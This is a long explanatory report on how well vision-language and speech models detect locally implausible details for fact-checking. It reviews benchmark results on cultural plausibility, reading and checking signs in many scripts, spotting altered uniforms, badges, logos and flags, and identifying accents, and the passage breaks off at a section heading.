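Some researchers use one model to grade pictures that another generates, which requires the grader to notice local mistakes. In *CuRe* (Rege, Nie and colleagues, 2025), three people from each of 64 countries rated generated pictures of their own country's food, clothes, buildings and celebrations. One question was "How likely can this image be found in your country?", which is nearly the same as asking whether the picture is locally plausible. Gemini 2.0 Flash answered the same questions.

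Rege and colleagues compared the two sets of ratings using rank correlation. Without ties, the formula is

ρ = 1 − 6 Σ dᵢ² / [n(n² − 1)],

where n is the number of pictures and dᵢ is the difference between picture i's place in the two rankings. Identical rankings give 1, and unrelated ones give about 0. On whether the picture could be found in the country, Gemini's correlation with local people was only 0.17 to 0.27, depending on which system had made the pictures. It was higher, at 0.37 to 0.41, on whether the picture showed the named item. Gemini was evidently better at recognising that something was meant to be jollof rice than at judging whether people in Ghana would see it as theirs.

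With only three raters per country, disagreement among them would lower the correlation even for a good judge. This may partly explain why the other automatic measures scored no higher than 0.28 on this question.

Gemini's written reasons reveal more specific failures. It tended to overlook shapes, textures and patterns that were wrong for the culture, especially in pictures meant to show Nigeria, Ghana or Iran. It also invented local details, for example in pictures of Ghanaian jollof rice and of Sami headwear from Finland. It praised a picture of Chuseok, a Korean harvest festival, for being accurate to Chinese culture. The researchers call this analysis exploratory and don't say how often each error occurred.

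Invented details are especially dangerous in verification because they can look like expert evidence. A checker who reads that "the embroidery is typical of northern Ghana" can't tell from the sentence whether the model had detected the embroidery, learned the pattern, or done neither. In *JEEM*, an AI grader overrated Emirati captions, which suggests that Gemini is not the only model with this weakness.

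### Do newer models notice more?

Newer versions have replaced most of the models in these studies. CAVE tested GPT-4o, o1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, all from late 2024. C³B tested older open models, and the newest in the fire study were Claude 4 models. CuRe used Gemini 2.0 Flash. The studies of social norms and Indian objects tested more recent models, including Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.2, but these also have successors. There don't appear to be published retests of CAVE, C³B, the fire pictures or CuRe's judging task with the strongest models of 2026, so their scores only show how earlier models performed.

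Models have clearly become better at noticing general oddities, but progress is uneven. In *Seeing Is Believing?* (2026), a benchmark of visual illusions and anomalies, GPT-4o averaged 43.4%, Gemini 2.5 Pro 55.0% and Gemini 3 Pro 69.2%. The chat version of GPT-5 scored 35.2%, less than the 39.6% GPT-4 Turbo got without seeing the pictures. GPT-4 Turbo's score also means that clues in the questions inflate the results.

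Models still often fail to notice that an object is missing a part. *MissingBench-Verified* (2026) tested nine models in public use on real photographs edited to remove an essential part of an object. The models gave the right answer on 40% to 70% of the photographs, compared with 98% for people. Telling the models that an object detector had not found the part closed only some of the gap. Noticing that a police uniform lacks its required name tape would be a similar task, but the model would also have to know that the tape is required.

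Expectations can interfere even with how models judge colour. *Can Vision-Language Models Truly Understand Images?* (2026) found that most models were right only about 30% of the time about objects with unusual colours. The researchers attribute this more to models expecting certain colours or attaching colours to the wrong object than to poor perception. The models included GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash, so newer ones may do better. The best models scored almost perfectly on Kelly and colleagues' easy questions, which suggests that many of the most obvious oddities will soon stop being a useful test, if they haven't already. Those scores reveal little about whether a model would notice a wrong patch, because it can see the patch perfectly and still accept it.

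### What a direct test would need

A direct test would start with authentic scenes from many places and change one local detail in each. For example, it might put an Indonesian patch on a Philippine police officer's uniform, or give a Dhaka bus the colours of a Kolkata bus. The authentic scenes should be edited with the same software, for instance by removing the genuine patch and putting it back. Otherwise a model could identify the altered scene from traces of the edit, as GPT-4o may have done with the half-elephant. A model should get credit for a pair only if it flags the altered scene for the right reason and accepts the authentic one.

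People who know the place have to decide what counts as wrong, as in NormViz, and specialists should check details such as rank badges. It would help to show the same scenes to people from elsewhere, because a mistake that outsiders also catch doesn't test local knowledge. WHOOPS! did the opposite and kept the oddities that were clear to everyone. Where local people disagree, the test should record the disagreement rather than discard the scene, because a confident answer from the model would then be an error.

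Several questions about each scene, asked in separate conversations, would show which step failed:

1. Is anything here wrong for Manila in 2026?
2. What is on the officer's left shoulder?
3. What patch do Philippine police wear there?
4. Is the patch in this picture the right one?

A model that fails only the first question has a problem with noticing, while one that passes the second but fails the third lacks the knowledge. The wording of the second question must not hint that anything is unusual, a rule from *Seeing is Believing* (2026), a benchmark that tests models such as GPT-5.5 on anomalous pictures. The fourth question also has to appear with authentic patches, to catch models that find fault with whatever the question mentions.

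The authentic scenes should include unusual ones, such as diaspora districts, film sets and the Cairo billboard with the wrong name for China. Researchers should count false alarms separately for each region, because an overall average could hide that a model rarely flags scenes from France but often flags scenes from Nigeria. Comparing regions reliably also takes far more ordinary pictures than the 52 in CAVE. Researchers would need about 200 authentic scenes from each region to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between false alarm rates of 10% and 20% at the usual 5% significance level.

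Finally, the model should be able to answer "I don't know what is normal here", and the scoring should make that worthwhile. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, abstaining earns 0 and a wrong answer costs c points. A model that is right with probability p expects

p − c(1 − p)

points from answering, so it should answer only if p is greater than c / (1 + c). With c set at 3, it needs to be more than 75% sure. Abstentions need a count by region as well, because a model that declined every question about Africa would raise no false alarms there and be of no use to anyone checking African pictures.

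## Can models read local signs and spot wrong ones?

Fact-checkers can test a sign more precisely than most local details, because they can copy its wording, translate it and search for it. Suppose someone shares a photograph of a police station that they say is in Kuala Lumpur, and the sign over the door reads "Kantor Polisi". The spelling is correct, but the words are Indonesian. A Malaysian station's sign would read "Balai Polis".

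To check a sign, a model may have to identify the script, transcribe the words, notice misspelt or meaningless text, and judge whether the language and wording belong on such a sign in that place. It can do well on some of these tasks and badly on others. Anyone can see that the menu board in the Philippine police clip had no readable text, but "Kantor Polisi" is spelled correctly and would fool most people outside the region. Researchers have mostly tested script identification and transcription.

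### Which scripts can models read?

Kargaran, Nikeghbal and colleagues (2026), in *GlotOCR Bench*, tested 14 models on 158 scripts. They took real text, up to 100 samples for most scripts and 4,000 for Latin, and rendered it in suitable fonts on a plain white background. The models had to transcribe it. The researchers scored each answer by its character error rate,

CER = min(1, (S + D + I) / N),

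where S, D and I are the numbers of wrong, missing and added characters, and N is the length of the correct text. They counted a transcription as acceptable if its error rate was at most 5%.

Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, the best model overall, transcribed 95.3% of Latin-script samples acceptably. It averaged 82.7% on nine other common scripts, including Arabic, Devanagari and Chinese characters. It scored only 7.7% on the remaining 148 scripts, on par with two specialised text-reading models.

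That last figure makes models look worse at reading modern street signs than they are, because the 148 scripts include Egyptian hieroglyphs and Linear B, and each counts as much as Tamil. Gemini scored zero on 130 of the scripts, so its whole average comes from the other 18. The table shows how often two general models answered in the right script and how often their transcription was acceptable.

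| Script | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, right script | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, acceptable | GPT-4.1, right script | GPT-4.1, acceptable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latin | 99.7 | 95.3 | 99.7 | 83.2 |
| Tamil | 100 | 99 | 100 | 73 |
| Gujarati | 100 | 98 | 100 | 48 |
| Devanagari | 100 | 93.5 | 100 | 65.8 |
| Bengali | 100 | 63 | 99 | 27 |
| Arabic | 99.8 | 58.8 | 99.8 | 39.5 |
| Burmese | 99 | 32 | 99 | 0 |
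| Khmer | 100 | 28 | 100 | 0 |
| Ethiopic | 100 | 19 | 100 | 0 |
| Thaana (Maldives) | 100 | 0 | 58 | 0 |
| Tifinagh (North Africa) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Gemini read Tamil and Gujarati at least as well as Latin. With Khmer and Ethiopic (the script used for Amharic), it always answered in the right script but usually got the text wrong. It could help confirm that a sign is in the right script for Cambodia or Ethiopia, but a checker couldn't rely on its reading of the text. The right-script columns may understate how well models identify scripts, because a model might be able to name a script it can't write.

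When models couldn't read a script, they seldom left the answer blank. Averaged over all models and scripts, 68.4% of the outputs were in the wrong script and only 6.0% were empty. The models mostly fell back on scripts that are common in training data, such as Latin, Arabic and Devanagari, but one specialised model, dots.ocr, returned nothing 42.1% of the time. These averages include ancient scripts, so users will see invented text less often with modern ones. Such text could still mislead a checker badly. For example, if a model transcribes a Maldivian sign in Arabic letters, a genuine photograph of Malé may seem to contain a foreign sign.

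Telling the model what to expect rarely helps it read the text. Kargaran and colleagues gave GPT-4.1 the language, the script and the exact set of characters in each image. Its score stayed the same for 125 of 149 scripts and rose by an average of 0.7 points. Chinese characters were the main exception. Their score rose by more than 20 points because the hint ruled out thousands of similar candidates. So for most scripts that a model can't read, a caption naming the country is unlikely to make the transcription reliable.

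An acceptable transcription can also be too inaccurate for a spelling check. A transcription of a 40-character sign may contain two wrong characters and still count as acceptable, but one wrong character is enough to create or hide a misspelling. Gemini transcribed 86.0% of the Latin samples without any errors. Suppose 5 of 100 genuine signs are misspelt, and a model copies those 5 correctly but makes a mistake in 14% of the other 95. About 18 signs will then look misspelt. If the model made mistakes as often as Gemini does on average in the nine other common scripts, about 37 would. Not every reading error looks like a misspelling, but a checker should still zoom in on a sign before concluding that it is misspelt.

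Neither model in the table is among the strongest now, and the differences between them suggest that the number of scripts models can read can grow quickly. Still, the test used clean printed text on a white background, which is about the easiest kind to read.

### Reading signs in real streets

*Bharat Scene Text* (De, Penamakuri and colleagues, 2025) labels about 126,000 words in 6,582 Wikimedia Commons photographs of Indian stations, shops, banks and streets. Most of the words are in English or one of 11 Indian languages. The typical word is small, covering 2,889 pixels, about the area of a square 54 pixels wide. One visual token in Gemma 3 covers about that much of the image, and the model may first have to shrink a large photograph, which makes the words even smaller.

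Their main measure compares the words a system reports with the words in the photograph:

WRR = 1 − (S + D + I) / N,

where the letters now count words instead of characters. An invented word costs as much as a missed one. GPT-4o averaged 0.13, ranging from 0.03 for Kannada to 0.36 for English. Google's dedicated text-reading service averaged 0.41.

GPT-4o also scored low in English, so unfamiliar scripts were only part of the problem. The model had to find every word in a cluttered photograph, including background text that a checker might not need. De and colleagues measured the effect of this step on their own system, which finds the text, identifies its language and then reads it. The system scored 0.36 on its own, 0.62 when they gave it each word's location, and 0.71 when they gave it the language as well. Cropping a photograph to the sign partly locates the text for the model, so it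 should improve the reading.

The researchers tested GPT-4o in October 2025 with a single short prompt, and newer models may do much better. Still, scores on clean text are a poor guide to how well models read street signs. GPT-4.1 transcribed 73% of the clean Tamil samples acceptably, while GPT-4o's word score on Tamil in the street photographs was 0.21, which is a large gap even though the models and measures differ.

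In *IndicVisionBench*, Faraz and colleagues tested text reading on 876 scanned pages in ten Indian languages from Wikisource, an online library. They measured character errors on a scale from 0 (perfect) to 100. Gemini 2.5 Flash had the lowest error in every language, from 1.8 for Marathi to 18.6 for Odia and 30.6 for Malayalam. GPT-4o ranged from 32.7 for Bengali to 78.5 for Malayalam. But Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite transcribed 81% of the clean Malayalam samples in *GlotOCR Bench* acceptably, so the script can't be the whole difficulty. The newer model may be better, or the scanned pages, some of them handwritten, may be harder to read. These pages are also unlike signs, and some models may have trained on their correct text, which is public.

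Identifying the script doesn't always identify the language. Hindi and Marathi both use Devanagari, and Assamese and Bengali share most of their letters. De and colleagues trained a classifier to sort cropped words into 12 languages. It was right 80.5% of the time and often confused the languages within each of these pairs. This confusion hardly matters for reading, and they merged each pair in their reading test. But it can matter a great deal for judging local plausibility, because a shop sign in Marathi is ordinary in Mumbai but unusual in Delhi. To tell such languages apart, a model has to recognise words as well as letters.

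### When the model repairs the mistake

Even a model that reads well can correct a mistake instead of reporting it. In *Cognitive Mismatch in Multimodal Large Language Models for Discrete Symbol Understanding*, Li, Kuang and colleagues (2026) asked nine models to find malformed characters in handwritten Chinese, such as characters with missing strokes. They often saw models silently replace a malformed character with the closest real one, which they call forced normalisation.

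One of their examples involves malformed versions of 推 ("push") and 荐 ("recommend"), two characters that together form the everyday word for "recommend". The correct response is to report both as malformed. Instead, some models wrote out the standard characters and reported no problem. Li and colleagues infer the cause from the answers, but the way these models work suggests how it could happen:

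1. The image encoder turns each malformed character into numbers close to those for the real one, because most of the strokes are in place.
2. The language model has to write its answer using characters in its vocabulary. The malformed shapes aren't in it, but 推 and 荐 are.
3. The model's experience of ordinary text also favours the real characters, since they form a common word.
4. The model writes 推荐. If it then looks for errors in its own transcription, it finds none.

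A fabricated shop sign with nearly correct characters could pass in the same way. The checker would receive a fluent transcription, translate it, and find that it suits the shop. A transcription in correct characters is misleading here because it removes the errors the checker needs to see.

Most models in this test had F1 scores below 2 out of 100, and only Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3 and GPT-4o did slightly better. But those scores don't measure how often normalisation occurs, because models also failed for other reasons. One open model often replied that it could not analyse the image. Others flagged correct characters, such as 违 ("violate"), as wrong, which would be a false alarm on a real sign. The five human annotators did well on the benchmark's basic recognition tasks, but they were highly educated and bilingual. The test used models from 2024 and 2025, and its handwritten text is harder to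 read than most printed signs.

Models also correct misspelt words in alphabetic scripts, even though they could copy the mistake exactly. In *When Low CER is Not Enough* (2026), a study of transcriptions of historical Uruguayan documents, Qwen 3.6 changed "avejas" to the correct Spanish "abejas" (bees), but kept the misspelling "permamentes". A checker therefore can't tell from a correctly spelt transcription whether the original was spelt correctly. DocTR, a conventional text-reading system, generally kept the original spelling but introduced reading errors.

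Comparing the two kinds of transcription could therefore help the checker decide where to zoom in. If a conventional reader and a vision-language model disagree about a word, either one of them has misread it or the vision-language model has corrected it, and the disagreement alone doesn't show which.

### Mistakes on real signs

Some wrong signs contain only real, well-formed words. *Vision Language Models Are Not (Yet) Spelling Correctors* (Liang and Zhang, 2025) presents the first benchmark of naturally occurring Chinese and English spelling errors in pictures. The models tested, including GPT-4o and Claude, did much worse than people, especially at correcting the errors.

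A later paper on the benchmark, *ReViCo* (2026), gives two examples of why context matters. A sticker on containers of black vinegar has the character 处 (*chù*, "place") where it should have 醋 (*cù*, "vinegar"). GPT-4o used the surroundings to correct it, while a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model did not. The Qwen model also struggled with a bakery sign that said "tongues" instead of "tongs". Both mistakes are real words, so a model can detect them only by inferring what the sign is for.

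Unlike the misplaced flags in ConfusedTourist, the surroundings help here. Context can show that "tongues" is wrong for a bakery, but it can also make a model read "tongs" when the sign says "tongues". As with badges, the checker can reduce this risk by starting with a crop and asking for a letter-by-letter transcription before showing the model the full picture. Liang and Zhang found consistent gains from two related changes: combining text reading with correction and giving the model background information.

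Vinegar and tongs are familiar in many countries. Spotting a wrong word on a sign for a local tax office or bus company would be harder, because it would also require knowing the correct local term.

### Telling real text from AI-made text

In *TextFake*, Zhang, Miao and colleagues (2026) tested whether models can detect AI-generated images full of text. Their benchmark has 10,000 real and 10,000 generated images in 28 languages. About 80% are screenshots, and the rest show paper documents. Gemini 3 Pro was right 77.9% of the time, Claude Sonnet 4.6 74.3% and GPT-5.4 67.6%.

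All three models leaned heavily towards answering "real". They accepted 93% to 99% of the real images, but recognised only 55.1% (Gemini), 50.9% (Claude) and 37.8% (GPT-5.4) of the fakes. A verdict of "real" was therefore weak evidence that an image was genuine.

The table gives overall accuracy for ten of the languages.

| Language | GPT-5.4 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
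| Marathi | 85.1 | 89.4 | 100.0 |
| Amharic | 93.9 | 89.8 | 84.2 |
| Indonesian | 80.9 | 87.2 | 86.7 |
| Burmese | 81.7 | 86.7 | 83.3 |
| Hindi | 72.2 | 75.9 | 86.1 |
| English | 65.6 | 77.2 | 77.5 |
| Urdu | 58.7 | 63.0 | 87.5 |
| Arabic | 53.5 | 58.1 | 72.0 |
| Portuguese | 46.0 | 58.2 | 58.8 |
| Thai | 61.3 | 50.0 | 54.6 |

The models did better on Marathi and Amharic than on English, so the results don't follow the usual pattern of better performance on well-documented languages. The script doesn't explain the results either, since Marathi and Hindi share Devanagari, yet all three models scored at least 12 points higher on Marathi than on Hindi. Generators write some languages better than others, so a high score may mean that the fakes were poor.

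The scores for individual languages probably come from small samples. GPT-5.4's 85.1% for Marathi matches 40 correct answers out of 47, but no number of correct answers out of the benchmark's 439 Marathi images rounds to that score. Some of Gemini's scores would fit even fewer images, so its 100% for Marathi is weak evidence that it never makes mistakes in that language. GPT-5.4's 32-point gap between Marathi and Arabic would be hard to explain by chance, even with only about 45 images in each language.

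But it could reflect a different mix of real and generated images. Because the models usually answer "real", they score higher on sets with more real images. At its overall accuracy rates for real and generated images, GPT-5.4 would score about 85% on any set that was four-fifths real. Zhang and colleagues matched the real and generated images by topic and type, which doesn't guarantee an even split within each language.

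Detecting generated text is also a different skill from reading it. In *GlotOCR Bench*, GPT-4.1 transcribed none of the Ethiopic samples acceptably. In *TextFake*, GPT-5.4 had its best result on Amharic, which uses the same script. GPT-5.4 may read Ethiopic better than GPT-4.1, but a model can also notice distorted letters or uneven spacing without being able to read the text.

The prompt encouraged this approach. It told the models to consider how well the text was rendered, whether there were visual flaws, whether the layout matched genuine platforms or print, and whether the content made sense for the claimed source. Only the last concerns meaning, and Zhang and colleagues say they wanted models to focus on visual evidence rather than on whether the content was plausible. *TextFake* therefore can't show whether a model would spot that a perfectly rendered notice uses another country's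 name for a ministry.

Street signs may be easier than these images in one respect, because they usually contain few words. The three models scored 87% to 93% on the tenth of the images with the least text, compared with 63% to 76% on those with a moderate amount. When the same generator made fakes without visible text, GPT-5.4 recognised 93.3% of them, but 37.8% of the fakes in *TextFake*. The benchmark doesn't include street scenes with one or two signs, which fall somewhere between these cases.

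### Does this sign belong here?

None of these studies tests whether a sign's language and wording suit the place. A "Kantor Polisi" sign in Kuala Lumpur would be readable, correctly spelt and perfectly rendered, but the wording is Indonesian. Similarly, a police station is usually a *delegacia* in Brazil and an *esquadra* in Portugal. A model trained on enough text from both countries can probably distinguish the two, but nobody appears to have measured whether it would apply that knowledge to a photograph. The error on the Cairo billboard is even harder to spot, because each word was correct Arabic and only the missing "People's" made the title wrong.

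A model also needs to know where signs in several languages are normal. In *Bharat Scene Text*, 4,518 of the 6,582 photographs (69%) contain English alongside at least one Indian language. This shows that mixed languages are normal in India, though it isn't the share of signs there that are bilingual, because some photographs show several signs and the researchers chose places and photographs to cover Indian languages. A model that treated English on an Indian shopfront as out of place would often flag ordinary scenes as wrong.

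Some mixtures of languages on a sign are still implausible. De and colleagues note that Indian signboards often combine Hindi, English and a regional language. The regional language depends on the state, and countries and cities also have their own customs or rules about which language comes first or has the largest letters. A station sign in Chennai with Hindi, English and Bengali would have the familiar three-language format but the wrong regional language. A direct test of local plausibility should include altered signs like this one.

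Models also need to be tested on real misspelt signs in more languages. Liang and Zhang's benchmark covers only Chinese and English, although hand-painted shop signs, informal spellings and uneven translations are common in many other places. Models might silently correct the spelling on a genuine sign, or notice the mistake and wrongly treat a real photograph as suspicious.

Until such tests exist, checkers can at least read a sign and judge it in separate steps. They can crop the sign, transcribe it with both a dedicated text reader and a chatbot, and compare the two transcripts with the picture. They can then search for the exact wording and the place name. If the same wording appears in local government pages or dated photographs, it is plausible. If the search finds nothing, the wording may be wrong, or the place may have little text online.

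## Can models check uniforms, badges and flags?

A fact-checker can search online for the words on a sign, but many badges have no words. To check one of these, the fact-checker has to find a picture of the genuine badge from the right force and year and compare the two. Several published checks of this kind show which parts of the work a model could do.

### A flag on a soldier's collar

Pakistani social media accounts shared a video in which Indian soldiers in a war zone cry, call the Pakistani army dangerous and ask to be rescued. *This video, showing Indian Army personnel saying that the "Pakistani Army is dangerous"…*, from the Indian fact-checking site Factly, first describes a soldier's collar, which had the Indian tricolour along its edge but was missing the saffron stripe on one side of the shirt. Noticing this takes almost no local knowledge, since a viewer who had never seen the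 Indian flag could still see that the two sides differed.

The checkers then looked through pictures of duty and combat uniforms to see whether any Indian soldier wears a flag on the collar, and found no examples. A single dated photograph can show that a badge exists, but ruling out a collar flag takes a reference collection that covers nearly every uniform the army has.

The check also depends on the date, because uniforms change. The government had recently released a new combat uniform design, so Factly compared the video with that too and again found no match. A checker with only older pictures could mistake a real soldier in the new uniform for a fake one, and so could a model whose training data predates the release.

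Factly also ran the video through two AI-media detectors, Hive and Deepfake-o-meter, which don't need knowledge of uniforms. Both strongly indicated that the video was AI-made. The checkers also found no credible report of the event, so the collar wasn't their only evidence.

A model could help spot mismatched stripes on a uniform if it processed the image in enough detail. Checking a uniform against every known one is harder to delegate to a model, because it has no list of the uniforms in its training data. It therefore has no reliable way to tell a uniform that doesn't exist from one that was missing from that data.

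### Clues in other clips

*Footage showing Burkina Faso leader is likely deepfake* (2025), by the British fact-checkers Full Fact, examines a speech of more than 25 minutes by Ibrahim Traoré, Burkina Faso's military ruler. A green pattern that didn't appear to belong to his usual uniform sweeps across his chest. The creases in the uniform are stronger evidence, because they line up exactly with those in a photograph from a July 2023 summit in Russia, which was probably the source of the fake. Matching the creases requires the right photograph and a close comparison, but no knowledge of Burkinabe uniforms.

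In a clip with 327,000 views on X by December 9, 2025, a man in American uniform announced that the US military would take over from the Nigerian army. Dubawa's Nigerian fact-check *Video of US Military officer announcing US takeover in Nigeria, AI-generated* points out that the lettering on his uniform was "U S. Army" instead of "U.S. Army". A model might well add the missing full stop when transcribing the lettering, just as models correct misspelt signs.

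The clue that required knowledge of Nigeria was a microphone labelled "Arise Mevon". No outlet by that name exists, though the name resembles that of the broadcaster Arise News. ICIR's *AI-generated video of U.S. military announcing takeover of Nigerian army circulates online* reached the same verdict without using the lettering on the uniform as evidence. It relied partly on tracing the clip to a TikTok account whose profile described its videos as "powered by AI".

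Some mistakes on American uniforms are easier to spot. Dubawa's *Videos of US troops preparing for military takeover in Nigeria, false* examined a clip in which a soldier's uniform had "U. ARAMRY" on it, which anyone who reads English can see is misspelled. Mistakes in rank badges take more expertise to notice. Gregory Daddis, a historian who served in the US Army for 26 years, told PolitiFact that several AI-generated videos of soldiers had rank insignia in the wrong place or with inaccurate symbols. The US Army is among the most photographed armies in the world, so these clips are an easy test of what a model knows about uniforms.

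The Quint's *Does This Video Show Indian & Pakistan Fans Fighting in Sri Lanka?* examines a video of a supposed brawl after India beat Pakistan at the 2026 men's T20 cricket World Cup. A Pakistan shirt in the video had the wrong logo and didn't match the official one. Teams change their kit, so the shirt has to be compared with the one in use at the time, and a fan may still wear an old or counterfeit shirt. Garbled lettering, text that appeared and vanished, and the results of two detection tools gave the Indian fact-checkers stronger evidence that the video was fake.

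Initials can also help trace the source of real footage that has a false caption. Annie Lab (2023) examined a clip from Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok, that users had linked to the coup in Niger. A search for the initials DSS and NCoS, which were visible in the clip, led to a Nigerian television report about secret police and prison officers clashing outside a court in Lagos.

### The nearest experiment

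Nobody appears to have published a benchmark of police or military uniforms by country, so no score shows how well any model knows Philippine, Nigerian or Indian uniforms, or whether it knows American ones better. The closest evidence is about famous logos and national flags.

In *Vision Language Models Are Biased*, Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025) tested whether five models could count the parts of a familiar design after a small change. They used image generators to change the number of stripes, curves, circles, points or prongs in the logos of two shoe brands and three car brands, shown on shoes and cars. An Adidas shoe, for instance, got a fourth stripe. They also used code to add or remove one star or stripe on 20 national flags. They then asked the models neutral questions about how many of these parts each image showed.

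The table shows the percentage of correct answers. All five models had scored 100% on the unaltered designs.

| Model | Shoe logos | Car emblems | Stars on flags | Stripes on flags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5.80 | 0.00 | 11.54 | 8.33 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 8.15 | 0.00 | 20.51 | 1.19 |
| GPT-4.1 | 25.36 | 1.11 | 3.21 | 1.19 |
| o3 | 21.01 | 1.11 | 5.13 | 4.76 |
| o4-mini | 27.54 | 0.00 | 18.59 | 7.14 |
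| Average | 17.57 | 0.44 | 11.79 | 4.52 |

For the altered logos, 93% of the answers gave the brand's usual number, and for the altered flags, 89% gave the flag's usual number. Random miscounting would have produced more varied answers.

Vo and colleagues suggest that models did worse on cars because the emblem is small compared with the vehicle. A police badge in a street scene is often small too. But size may not be the whole explanation, because average accuracy across the benchmark rose by less than three points when the researchers tripled the pictures' width and height. That average also covers animals, board games and optical illusions, so a larger picture might still help with car emblems.

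### Why memory overrode sight

The models seem to have recognised the subject and answered with its usual number from memory. When Vo and colleagues removed the backgrounds, which made the subjects harder to recognise, average accuracy rose from 17.05% to 38.14%. When they wrote the subject's name above the picture, accuracy fell by 4.5 points. A caption that names a police force could similarly make a model less accurate when it checks a badge.

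To find out where visual information gets lost, Vo and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the internal activations of LLaVA-OneVision, a small open model, as it processed images of animals with four or five legs. The classifier told the two groups apart with 95.3% accuracy from the image encoder's output and 89.1% from the language model's last layer. The model's own answers were right only 49.7% of the time, no better than guessing, and it answered "four" for 99.4% of the five-legged animals. The researchers conclude that the encoder captured the extra leg and the language model overrode it.

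This may overstate what the encoder detected, because an image generator had added the extra legs and the classifier could have learned to recognise traces of the editing. But the model did better, at 65.5%, when telling four plain rectangles from five, where it had no memorised number to rely on.

Simple instructions hardly helped. Telling the models to rely only on what was visible added 1.9 points across the benchmark, and asking them to double-check added 2.7. Zooming and cropping looked more promising. When o4-mini used these tools on a logo question, it was right 68.75% of the time, but it used them on only about one logo question in nine, and those may have had easier pictures.

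### Do newer models do better?

In a later run by Vo and colleagues, GPT-5 scored 15.0% on the altered logos and 25.8% on the altered flags. Alam (2026), in *Beyond Perception Errors*, repeated these tests on 14 models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. They averaged 13.9% on logos and 25.9% on flags, although ten of the 14 were fairly small open models. Flipping the pictures upside down and replacing the subject's name with a neutral word raised scores a lot on animals, but only by about two points on logos and three on flags.

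*CounterCount* (Alzahrani, Bin Hemid and colleagues, 2026) ran a larger test of the same kind on 16 models, including GPT-5.6 Luna, Claude Sonnet 5 and Qwen3.8 27B. Average accuracy fell from 91.6% on ordinary pictures to 49.5% on altered ones, while people scored 97.5% on the altered ones. Claude Sonnet 5 scored highest on ordinary pictures, at 96.9%, but got 47.5% on altered ones.

Models scored 78% on altered flags, which were among the easier pictures. This score isn't directly comparable with the much lower flag scores from earlier tests. Many of the changes in *CounterCount* are easier to see, such as a second red circle on the Japanese flag, and the main version offers four answers to choose from. Models did worse on altered currency symbols, including the Nigerian naira sign. They averaged only 66% on the unaltered symbols, so the alterations don't explain all of their mistakes.

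Models incorrectly gave the usual number of parts in about two-thirds of cases where a part had been removed, compared with 22% to 36% of cases where one had been added. They may therefore be more likely to miss a fabricated badge with one star too few than one with one star too many.

Alzahrani and colleagues turned reasoning off for most of these tests. Turning it on for four open models raised accuracy by 3.8 points, and warning all 16 models to expect altered pictures raised it by 4.3 points. In *When Words Speak Louder than Images* (2026), five models gave less accurate final answers when expectations were very strong, even after they had answered every question about the visual evidence correctly.

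All these tests use designs that models are supposed to know well. A model has probably seen far fewer Philippine police patches than Adidas logos, so its memory may interfere less with what it sees, but it also has less to compare the patch with. We therefore can't infer from the scores how often models would catch a wrong patch like the one in the Philippine police clip. The scores do show that a model can know a design well and still miss a change in it.

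Image generators also tend to reproduce the familiar version of a logo. When Vo and colleagues asked Gemini 2.0 Flash for an Audi with five rings, it often drew the usual four. A generator is therefore likely to get a famous emblem right and to make up details on a badge it has rarely seen. This may make errors on obscure badges harder to catch, because the model checking the image also has the least knowledge of them.

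### Comparing with a genuine picture

A checker can make up for missing knowledge by giving the model a picture of the genuine badge. *Seeing What Is Actually There* (Sun, Tu and colleagues, 2026) tested how much this helps. Its benchmark includes 455 edited pictures of fashion logos and monograms. Averaged over eight models, 68.4% of answers about these pictures described the usual design instead of the one shown. The prompts deliberately reminded the models of the usual design, so this figure is a stress-test result, not an everyday error rate.

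Showing the original beside the altered picture raised GPT-5's accuracy across all five subject areas by 7.8 points, to a little over half. Claude Sonnet 4 gained only 0.7 points from the comparison, but 11.8 from a zoomed view of the altered part. Most of the open models gained nothing from crops or zoomed views. On the fashion pictures, the side-by-side comparison helped, while crops and zoomed views did little or lowered accuracy. Sun and colleagues also chose the right area to crop, which a checker would have to find without help.

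A reference picture is only useful if the collection contains the right one. Each entry needs the force, garment, rank and years of issue, as well as the source, because an undated picture from a costume seller could be wrong in its own way. Suppose a collection covers a share c of the genuine uniforms that turn up in videos, and a comparison with the right entry fails with probability e. A checker who treats every failed match as a mistake will wrongly flag

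1 − c(1 − e)

of all genuine uniforms. With 90% coverage and a 10% failure rate, that is 19%. Coverage is likely to be lowest for small forces that publish little online, so false alarms would be most common there. "No match found" is a safer answer than "this uniform is fake".

### Why uniforms are hard even for people

A country may have several police forces, an army, prison guards, border guards and private security firms, some of which wear similar colours. The Lagos clip showed officers from two services in one scene, and someone who compared them with the regular police uniform would have wrongly judged both uniforms to be mistakes.

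New uniforms rarely reach everyone on the same day, so two colleagues may correctly wear different versions during a changeover. Reservists and officers in remote posts may keep wearing the old version for years.

Irregular forces are even harder to check. A militia or village guard may have no dress code, and its members may combine army trousers with football shirts and home-made badges. Surplus and donated clothing also crosses borders, so camouflage made for one army can end up on another country's soldiers or on a farmer. No reference collection can list all these combinations, and local reporters may be the only people who know which are common.

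A robber in real security camera footage may be wearing a police costume with a patch that no force has ever issued. If he bought or stole a genuine uniform instead, every detail will match the reference picture, but he still won't be a police officer.

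## Can models tell that an accent is wrong for the place?

A man in a stolen uniform might still give himself away by speaking with an accent from another country. In a leaked recording, the voice may be the only local detail. Fact-checkers in Bolivia and elsewhere have had to assess such recordings. Speech language models are multimodal models that can process recorded speech without a separate transcript. They often understand accented speech well but are much worse at identifying the accent.

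### Accent, dialect and language

*Voxlect* (Feng, Huang et al., 2025) defines a dialect as a variety of a language spoken by a regional or social group. A dialect can differ from the standard language in pronunciation, grammar and vocabulary, while an accent involves only pronunciation, rhythm and intonation. Suppose a clip is said to show a protest in Lima. Portuguese chants would be in an unexpected language, and Argentine vocabulary would point to an unexpected dialect. A speaker who uses only words that any Peruvian would use could still have a Chilean accent.

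Models are much better at identifying a speaker's language than their dialect. Bharadwaj, Li and colleagues (2026) present PRiSM, a benchmark of how well AI systems handle the sounds of speech, in *Realization in Speech Models*. Gemini 2.5 Flash had an F1 score of 91.5 out of 100 at telling 24 languages apart, but it was right 6.5% of the time at identifying where in India's Hindi-speaking region a speaker came from.

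### What a transcript leaves out

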